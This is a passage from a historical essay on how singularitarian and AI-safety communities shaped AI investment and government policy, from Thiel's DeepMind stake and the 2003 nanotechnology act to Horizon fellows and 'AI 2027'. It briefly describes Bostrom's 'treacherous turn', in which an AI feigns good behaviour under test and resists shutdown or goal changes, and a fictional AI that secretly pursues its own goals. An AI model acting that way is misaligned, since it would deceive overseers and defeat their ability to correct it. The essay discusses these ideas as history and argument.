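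Thiel had none of this in 2010. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet him, which suggests that Hassabis knew of few other investors who would listen. Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have started later or smaller, or its founders might have stayed in universities. Futurist belief, and the conference built around it, may well have been decisive in this case.

DeepMind's early funding could not have sustained it for much longer. The company lost £282 million in 2017, about 140 times what it had first raised. Only a very rich owner could pay for that, and Google had commercial reasons to want the best AI researchers. Neural networks had won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012, and large technology companies were hiring as many experts in them as they could. These companies would have built powerful AI without the Singularity Summit, though perhaps some years later and with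 less talk of AGI.

Still, Thiel's first small investment in DeepMind, which followed a conversation about chess, may have had large consequences. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Suppose there is an even chance that DeepMind needed Thiel, that OpenAI needed DeepMind, and that Anthropic needed OpenAI. If the three are independent, the chance that Anthropic needed Thiel's investment is one in eight. The even odds are only illustrative, but confidence should fall quickly as the chain gets longer.

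Later investment in AI companies has three alternative explanations to futurist belief. Scaling made progress look predictable, products brought in revenue, and no large technology company wanted its rivals to own the best models. Musk had recognized the problem of cost by January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed with him that a non-profit could not raise enough to compete, and suggested that becoming a for-profit company might attract a lot of investment. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. Many of its current shareholders had reasons to own a stake that did not depend on any view about the singularity.

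Belief may still affect how much investors will pay and how long they will wait. Its influence is easiest to see where it conflicts with ordinary business advice. Thiel stopped investing when AI became expensive, and Son tried to sell ARM, so both put business considerations ahead of the futurist vision. Son now faces a harder test, because SoftBank has taken a $10 billion loan whose safeguards are tied to its OpenAI shares. If the share price falls sharply, his lenders may demand repayment even if he wants to keep waiting.

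## Futurist ideas in government reports before 2017

Between 2000 and 2016, futurists' ideas about superhuman AI reached official documents in the United States, Europe and Japan, and one of them became part of American law, but they produced almost no policy on AI. An official who believes in the singularity has to persuade colleagues, committees and a budget office, whereas an investor can bet his own company's money on it. This section begins with nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, because Congress was setting up a large programme for it just as futurists were linking it to superhuman machines.

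### The Foresight Institute and the nanotechnology programme

Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers", machines much smaller than a cell that would build things molecule by molecule. If assemblers could copy themselves, they would make almost any product cheap. He warned that they might also escape and consume the living world, which he called the "grey goo" problem. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public and officials for this technology, and in 1992 he explained it to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore.

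President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology", but the initiative paid for work on materials, electronics and medicine rather than the assemblers he had proposed. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that none of the initiative's specific technical challenges involved self-replicating machines. Foresight's publicity probably made the field more exciting to politicians, but in the Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), the economist Joseph Kennedy attributed the field's growth largely to new instruments for seeing and moving atoms, and to the electronics industry's need for smaller components.

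Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who had championed the federal programme. Smalley argued that a machine would have to hold every atom around a chemical reaction at once to control it. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already build molecules precisely without them. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange on 1 December 2003, two days before President Bush signed a law giving the programme a permanent basis.

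Peterson asked the House Science Committee to settle the question with a review by unbiased physicists, and warned that it would be "militarily disastrous" if a democracy did not develop molecular manufacturing first. The committee agreed to a version of this. According to its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the National Academy of Sciences would decide whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if it was, estimate when it would arrive and recommend a research agenda.

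The final law instead asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do in a growing crystal. Scientists already knew that this worked. A trade newsletter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, compared the new study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, whose NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied for the bill, telling a reporter that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". His remark shows that the industry's lobbyists wanted Drexler's ideas kept out, but it does not show who changed the wording.

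Foresight did slightly better in 2006, when the Academy's reviewers recommended experiments to test how far builders could go beyond simple self-assembly. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University two years later, sat on both the review committee and Foresight's board. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* speculates that he had a big role in this passage and expresses hope that federal money will follow, but no large federal programme to build assemblers did.

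### Converging technologies

Futurists also had sympathisers inside the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. Mihail Roco, an engineer, was its senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist, ran some of its computing programmes. In 2002 they edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which grew out of a workshop that the NSF and the Department of Commerce sponsored in December 2001. Roco and Bainbridge argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging, and that the government should make it a national priority to use them to improve people's abilities.

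Roco and Bainbridge listed benefits that might arrive within ten to twenty years, including fast direct connections between brains and machines. They also expected robots and software agents to become far more useful by working on principles compatible with human goals. Alignment researchers are trying to achieve the same thing, but Roco and Bainbridge presented it as a benefit of progress and did not explain how engineers would achieve it. In an essay they published, the virtual reality designer Warren Robinett considered what people could do if they fully understood the brain, including moving their minds to new hardware.

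Bainbridge shared such hopes. In his account of apocalyptic AI, Geraci reports that Bainbridge later helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. So in this case one of the official authors was a transhumanist. NSF staff could hold conferences and publish the results, but they could not create a national programme, and Congress never funded one for human enhancement. The four-field grouping remained in use as a term, and Kennedy wrote in 2007 that the nanotechnology initiative had adopted it.

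The European Commission asked its own expert group to respond. *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote up for the group in 2004, accepted that the fields were merging but rejected the American goal. The group preferred engineering "for the mind", meaning tools that help people think, to engineering "of the mind", meaning changes to their brains. It wanted Europeans to choose social goals first and then look for technologies to serve them, with social scientists involved from the start. Nordmann later argued in *IEEE Spectrum* against the idea of a singularity.

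The European answer had a small effect on research spending, since the Commission later funded a few studies of convergence, and it gave officials who assess new technologies a shared vocabulary. It did not lead to rules about advanced AI, which the group had treated mainly as an American enthusiasm. Officials who looked further ahead also risked ridicule. Geraci recounts that the polling company Ipsos MORI prepared a paper for the British government's science office that considered intelligent machines possible but unlikely, and some scientists dismissed it as uninformed.

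### Kurzweil's testimony and the clause on superhuman AI

On 9 April 2003, the House Science Committee heard from four witnesses on the social effects of nanotechnology. Two of them, Kurzweil and Peterson, were futurists. The committee's staff had given members a summary of an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species.

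In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told the committee that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 175 in volume. At this rate, most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He expected machine intelligence to vastly exceed biological intelligence well before 2050, but thought it should still count as human because human civilisation would have produced it.

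His advice was much less dramatic than his forecast. He thought existing regulation was enough for the products then coming to market, and he opposed abandoning whole fields of technology, as he had elsewhere. He wanted more money for defences against engineered diseases, and thought 3 to 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget should go to ethical, legal and social questions, as in the Human Genome Project. As evidence that society could handle self-replicating technology, he pointed to computer viruses, which an almost unregulated software industry had kept to a nuisance. Langdon Winner, a political scientist on the panel, objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, while nanotechnology products would enter people's bodies and the environment.

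The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) is the transcript of a hearing at which Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, questioned the witnesses about AI. He told them that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe" and compared humanity's position with that of Neanderthals meeting their successors. He asked each of them how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any human's. Kurzweil answered 26 years, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner hoped it would never happen and asked why the public should pay to create a race of "post-humans".

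Three weeks later the committee met to amend the bill. Sherman proposed that research on social and ethical concerns should include the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", and the committee accepted this by voice vote. It voted down a proposal by Sherman and a colleague to reserve at least 5 per cent of the money for research on social and ethical effects, a figure Colvin had suggested at the hearing and Kurzweil had supported. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) puts the bill's total at $2.36 billion over three years, so the proposal would have guaranteed about $118 million. The full House then passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

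The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* uses more specific final wording than Sherman's. It requires the programme to ensure that people consider societal concerns while developing nanotechnology, including its possible use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Another section orders a one-time study of whether responsible development needs standards or guidelines, and lists AI among the study's subjects.

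Sherman comes closer than any other politician of the period to passing all four steps of the test of influence. He had encountered the idea, since he mentioned Kurzweil's writing when he asked his question. His later record suggests he believed it. In 2019 he was still warning about a "successor species", and his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that Congress endorse research to stop AI developing ambition and self-preservation. He also acted, by writing the clause. He might have had the same worry without reading Kurzweil, since Joy's essay was well known, but Joy traced his own alarm to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil.

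Sherman accepted Kurzweil's forecast but not his optimism. He also came to remember the evidence as stronger than it was. In *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2019) wrote that the consensus of the experts at the hearing had been roughly 25 years, but only the two futurists had given answers near that figure.

Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. The timing makes this doubtful, because the government's annual request for the programme had already risen 83 per cent, from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, before Kurzweil testified. Members of both parties supported the bill because they expected a market worth $1 trillion and feared losing it to Japan, South Korea and Europe.

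The law's general provision on societal concerns affected budgets. In 2005 the NSF founded centres for the study of nanotechnology in society at two universities. But there is no public sign that the clause on superhuman AI led any agency to write a rule or start a programme on controlling AI. The law also authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that those authorisations ended with the 2008 budget year, while many other provisions had no end date. The clause on AI was still in the law after Congress amended it in December 2022.

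### The singularity in a congressional paper

Kennedy's 2007 paper for Congress's Joint Economic Committee appeared under the name of Jim Saxton, the committee's senior Republican. Kennedy borrowed Roco's timetable of four generations of nanotechnology, from stain-resistant cloth to machines designed molecule by molecule, and added a fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

He wrongly wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate becomes almost infinite. A quantity that doubles every year always grows by 100 per cent a year, and it is finite on every date. Even Kurzweil had rejected the faster kind of growth that does reach infinity. A member of Congress who relied on the paper would have thought that any steady doubling led mathematically to the singularity.

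Kennedy did not commit himself to the forecast, however. He introduced his judgment that nanotechnology is so important with the words "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity", although Geraci presents the paper as basing that importance on the possibility of a singularity. Kennedy expected daily life to change much more slowly than science. He pointed out that companies had taken over a decade to get from replacing their typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the internet.

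The paper also addressed alignment risk by discussing Joy's fear that a superior machine intelligence might not act solely in humanity's interest. Kennedy found Joy's technological forecast much more believable than his fears of harm. He argued that technology's benefits had always outweighed its dangers, and that society could avoid this danger only by giving up the benefits of automation. The past is weak evidence here, because people managed earlier technologies by correcting their mistakes, and Joy feared a machine that might prevent correction. Kennedy recommended labeling products that contain nanomaterials, requiring companies to disclose safety tests and giving the nanotechnology initiative its own funding. None of his recommendations concerned AI, although the paper had a few paragraphs on the singularity under a separate heading.

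### Why access produced so little

The futurists who testified before Congress asked it to do little about AI. Kurzweil forecast superhuman intelligence but thought the rules in place in 2003 were adequate for the time being, and Peterson wanted a study of molecular manufacturing. Neither recommended a specific AI regulation or a laboratory to fund. Sherman had to come up with a request himself, and he obtained only a requirement to consider the matter.

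Few researchers could have used the money anyway. In 2001 the NSF had invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. Research on controlling advanced AI was even less developed, and Yudkowsky had only just decided that his institute should stop trying to build it until he knew it was safe. If Sherman had won his 5 per cent, most of it would probably have gone to toxicology and social science, which at least had established researchers and an immediate problem. Colvin pressed for such work because consumers were already putting nanoparticles on their skin.

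The predicted dates also made it easy for officials to delay. Sherman told the witnesses to choose a number of years longer than anyone would hold them to, because "we will forget your answer in less than a decade". The state of AI in 2003 gave officials little reason to hurry, and associating with futurists was a disadvantage for scientists seeking grants. Even Peterson admitted that fears about distant nanotechnology were spreading to current research. Kennedy reported in 2007 that policymakers were hardly debating long-term threats to humanity.

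### Japan in 2015 and the White House in 2016

By 2015 machine learning was improving quickly, and governments were beginning to study AI in its own right. That February, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened a group of experts to consider a future of increasingly intelligent computer networks. Japanese writers were already discussing Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 as the "2045 problem". The group examined this as a possibility but did not make it an official prediction.

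Its report that June led to more than the American documents had. The ministry set up a second group to consider principles for AI, and in April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then the minister and later prime minister, proposed eight of them to her G7 counterparts. One was controllability, meaning that developers should be able to keep control of their systems. The ministry kept it in its 2017 draft guidelines, and Japan's work contributed to the AI principles that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The guidelines and both sets of principles were voluntary. Japan was also hosting the G7 in 2016 and wanted a subject on which to lead, and a computer had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the month before Takaichi made her proposal. The 2045 forecast helped start the discussion, but Japan might well have proposed similar principles without it.

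President Obama's science office held public workshops on AI in 2016, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments. Yudkowsky's institute submitted some. That October the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described the intelligence explosion fairly but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Officials agreed with what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. They also argued that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should address current security, privacy and safety problems and fund long-term research.

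If that were true, officials would have had no need to decide whether Bostrom was right. The claim is plausible for the first few million dollars of research, which would be useful either way, but less so for anything that takes a long time to prepare. A government that expected superintelligence in fifteen years would have had reason to start training many more safety researchers and negotiating with China at once, while one that expected it in sixty could have waited. So the argument depended heavily on the forecast of "decades", which looks much less reliable ten years later.

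The concern had slightly more influence than that conclusion suggests. A research plan that the White House released alongside the report had a short section on long-term safety and "value alignment", including the possibility of self-improving AI, but it came with no funding. The main report also recommended that a government subcommittee watch for milestones in AI and that companies warn officials when one was near, though the companies had no legal duty to do so.

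## How safety-focused communities reached officials

In 2016, the White House set aside worries about superintelligence. By September 2023, senators were holding closed meetings on AI, and at least two of the aides in the room were paid by a programme that a foundation worried about human extinction had started. The safety-focused communities got that far partly by acquiring what Kurzweil and Peterson had lacked when they testified in 2003: first a base in a famous university, then the signatures of leading scientists, and then enough money to employ the experts whom officials consulted.

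### An Oxford institute and a bestseller

Bostrom continued his earlier work at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Members of the Extropian email list had discussed much of the same material in the 1990s, but a civil servant could more easily cite an Oxford philosopher in a briefing. The institute closed in April 2024 after a long dispute with the faculty. By then its former researchers worked at AI companies, think tanks and foundations.

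*Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, explained the danger in steps that readers without technical training could follow. Bostrom first argues that a highly intelligent machine could still have a pointless goal. He then argues that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to stay switched on, stop people from changing the goal, and gather resources. A machine that understood this would behave well while people could still correct it, so its good behaviour in tests would prove little. Once it was too powerful to stop, it could drop the pretence, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

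The argument assumes a machine that relentlessly pursues a fixed goal. Bostrom wrote before there were chatbots that learned from human writing, and these do not obviously work that way. His point about tests holds up better, because it applies to any system that can tell when somebody is testing it.

Fisher and Severini say the book hugely influenced elite opinion. The best evidence is praise from Musk, Altman and Gates, wealthy businessmen who held no public office. Officials mostly learned of its argument later, from people who had read it.

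### Three appeals from scientists

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with Jaan Tallinn and others, held a meeting in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists. Bostrom, Musk and Hassabis attended, along with leading academic researchers. The mild open letter that followed called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and the accompanying list of topics ranged from employment and law to the control of very advanced systems. Stephen Hawking and thousands of researchers signed the letter, though many of the researchers would probably have refused to sign one that predicted disaster.

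Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. About 300 teams applied in the first round, and 37 shared roughly $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. Musk's money gave computer scientists at ordinary universities a reason to work on AI safety, so ministers who later wanted independent advice had more experts to choose from.

The institute was much bolder in its second letter, published in March 2023. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a halt if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who was already setting up xAI. No leading laboratory stopped, but a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law responded that they shared some of the concerns in the letter and called for a world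 summit.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable priorities. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the call for a pause. They could sign because the statement did not commit them to anything. The range of signatories made it hard for officials to dismiss, but because it proposed no policy, officials could attach whatever policy they already favoured.

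### Thirteen days to the United Nations

On 12 June 2023, 13 days after the statement appeared, António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had actually asked for AI risk to be given a similar priority to nuclear war, without comparing the size of the dangers. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) then attributed the comparison to Guterres himself, which gave it the UN's authority.

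The transcript of the briefing, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, supports a weaker link between the statement and Guterres's proposals than the direct response Fisher and Severini describe. Guterres had called the briefing to present a policy paper on misinformation. He pointed to three UN proposals already in preparation and insisted that new fears "must not distract us" from the harm that digital platforms were already doing. He then spent most of his time on that harm.

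Guterres made his best-known proposal in answer to a reporter. He said he would look favourably on an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, but that only member states could create one. OpenAI's leaders had suggested something similar three weeks before, and he mentioned that the company's chief executive had recently attended a meeting of his senior managers. He may well have got the idea from OpenAI, since the extinction statement did not contain it.

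Guterres had also seen the technology for himself. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), he described himself as "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. When he launched his advisory body that October, he talked about watching an app make him deliver a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak. Bostrom and Tegmark had taken their warning to a meeting at UN headquarters in October 2015, but no Secretary-General was quick to repeat it. By 2023 the warning had changed less than the AI products and the list of people endorsing the warning. The advisory body's final report, in September 2024, stopped short of recommending an agency.

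### Grants and think tanks

A public statement can bring a subject to an official's attention. In Washington, think tank staff often write the briefing papers that follow. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, paid for many of those papers.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, describes its spending. The table lists the main grants related to AI policy.

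| Recipient | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, for risks from advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

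Jason Matheny's career shows how funding and people reached the same institutions. He was the founding director of CSET, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and later became chief executive of RAND, one of the oldest American defence think tanks. Open Philanthropy let him spend both RAND grants at his discretion. In September 2023 he also joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested early.

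In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final. That September Alstott testified to a Senate panel. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney later joined three colleagues in proposing federal oversight of the most extreme AI risks, but Congress did not enact it. He is one of the few politicians whose contact, stated belief and later action are all consistent with influence, although "underscored" suggests that he was frightened before Alstott spoke.

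RAND and CSET both told Politico that funders do not influence their findings. That may be true, but funders can still influence which subjects are studied. If a foundation pays for 20 analysts to study catastrophic risk, officials will receive more papers on that subject and fewer on whatever the analysts would otherwise have studied, even if the foundation never tells the analysts what to conclude.

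According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due from the White House the following week. As chief executive, he had reason to be generous about his staff's impact when addressing them, but his claim is easier to check than most because he named particular decisions.

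### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays experts in AI and biotechnology to work full-time in Washington for a year or two. A 1970 US law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies, so a senator gets a specialist for free.

Horizon began with a grant of nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In 2023 it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations. It has received millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money from wealthy donors. Horizon takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

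Horizon chooses fellows from those who apply, the fellows decide which offices to approach, and the offices decide whom to take. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), the 2027 fellows will train remotely from January to March while keeping their jobs, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They will then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who already work on technology policy. In April and May they will approach offices, and Horizon will help with introductions and interview practice. Most fellows get more than one offer.

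Horizon has grown quickly. The charity adviser Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements in an earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Early in 2026, Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* put the total at more than 80 since 2022, with 35 more people in training, its largest group so far. By July, Horizon was telling applicants that they would join more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress, an older programme that does similar work, placed 15 people in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. All 15 went to Congress, while Horizon also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks.

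By late 2025 the Washington Examiner had found nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

### The charge against the network

In 2023 Chuck Schumer relied on three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, to help him prepare AI legislation. Politico found that each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for AI companies, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

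Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that fellows and think tanks with the same backer would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the leading companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Horizon's original funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked how people would feel if the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paid for foreign-policy staff through a separate foundation.

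Open Philanthropy answered that strict rules would burden the largest companies most, because small ones were not building dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The senators' offices said senators make their own decisions. Young's office added that its fellow had little to do with AI. A Senate committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law to subsidise chip factories.

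People on both sides agreed that offices wanted the help because they lacked expertise in AI. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, notes that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go into government, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Zwetsloot told Politico that he would like government to have enough experts of its own to make his programme unnecessary. The shortage explains the demand for fellows, but it doesn't answer Skaggs's complaint about disclosure, because an office that lacks experts can still tell the public who pays for its fellows.

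Horizon denies selecting people for their beliefs. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document promised "ideological diversity" and asked for no particular worldview. Some of the strongest complaints since then have come from people worried about human extinction. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, one of them warned that many of Horizon's people do not share this worry, and that some fellows work against efforts to reduce the risk. He based this on conversations, and added that other people had told him of different experiences. Still, people with this worry would be unlikely to complain about the programme if it were a disciplined lobby for their view.

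Zwetsloot also says that Horizon does not send fellows to particular offices. The matching process supports his claim, but a fellow who fears extinction can still apply to whichever office is writing the licensing bill.

Fellows' work is easiest to see in export controls. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow supporting controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studying them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator with a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Banks could have backed the policy without a fellow's influence, since many senators wanted to keep chips from China for military reasons. The Senate added his bill to its version of the annual defence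 legislation, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

Schumer and his three colleagues published their AI "roadmap" in May 2024. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* treats the roadmap's section on "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" as a sign of the safety community's influence. The placement of fellows with Heinrich, Rounds and Young is consistent with that reading. Yet the senators' most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation, and they did not propose licensing.

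### Two texts inside the White House

Some ideas reached the top of government without passing through any of these institutions. In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he distrusted its approach to safety, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that uses AI to automate its own research. By late 2027 the company's best system is secretly pursuing its own goals, a Chinese rival is only months behind, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee decides to keep racing, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it slows down, switches to a system whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control.

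The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. He clearly knew the idea and did not dismiss it. But he focused on the race that drives the plot, even though *AI 2027* includes an ending in which racing is fatal. Thirty years earlier, Vinge's readers had also been able to take up the race and disregard the danger.

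The second text is a collection of essays on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where rationalists write about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that he had discussed ideas from LessWrong at the White House. Krishnan came to government from the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, who regards people worried about AI as either naive or self-interested, so he might have raised the ideas in order to argue against them. Still, his remark shows that people near the president had heard ideas that began in amateur posts.

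### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, began studying this network with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022. They published the results in 2024 as *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into a single epistemic community, a description *Whose Safety?* later adopted. They examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

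Their opening example is an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and then notices that the same circle is influencing journalists and governments. Each step makes the next one easier, because members learn both what to worry about and where to work from the same forum. Horizon, a career programme, and "AI 2027", a forecast, both fit this description.

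In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes the community of 2022 as fairly small but very well funded. It had its own canon of books, philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which sent the media and policymakers figures on how many people expect AI to kill everyone. Ahmed is a critic who calls the fears speculative, but she rejects the suggestion that the community distorted these institutions. She thinks it used them as their designers intended and as other interests always have, and that how quickly they gave in showed how fragile they were. She also says that many sceptics on the fringes became worried when they saw ChatGPT.

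*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also concludes from the study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes publishing research materials so that outsiders can check them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that by building outside universities, the field avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Officials risk counting the same opinion several times, because a forecast, a think-tank paper and a fellow's memo may look like three sources when their writers all learned from the same forum.

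Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the community sustains itself. They did not compare policies made with and without its involvement, so their study is better evidence of how the community could influence policy than of how much it did.

### Transhumanism in a respectable form?

Some critics go further and question the community's real purpose. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once supported such ideas, argued that safety work belongs to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading transformed minds through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority).

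Historical documents support the critics' account of the field's origins, as the early careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky show. Gleiberman adds evidence that the respectable tone was partly deliberate. In 2002 James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists that they would win more support if they dropped their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and called for government action to make new technologies safe and fair. The same year, Yudkowsky's institute told donors that the singularity was "the most effective means we know for investing a given amount of money" to do good. Effective altruists used nearly the same pitch a decade later. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also traces the field's culture to transhumanism, and to the older science of cybernetics.

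Gleiberman's claim about present aims is harder to establish. She argues that a movement that warns its own technology could kill everyone no longer looks recklessly optimistic, and becomes the natural candidate to build the safe version. She borrows a criticism from Alfred Nordmann, who wrote Europe's reply to the American convergence report, that speculative writers move from "if this happens" to "we must prepare now" without showing that it is likely to happen. She also points to Open Philanthropy's grants. Its grant to OpenAI was meant for safety work, but OpenAI then set off an industry-wide race. The foundation also gave about $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains and over $8 million to research on reversing ageing, both old transhumanist interests. One researcher it supported for safety work later co-founded a company that makes robots to replace warehouse staff.

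These examples show that safety money often advanced the technology, but they are weaker evidence of a disguise. If optimism about AI counts as transhumanism and alarm counts as inoculation, it is hard to think of anything a safety advocate could say that would count against the theory. Moskovitz and Tuna have also given hundreds of millions of dollars to charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poverty, which makes it less likely that their philanthropy is a cover. Gleiberman acknowledges in a footnote that effective altruists hold diverse views and that she is describing the predominant one.

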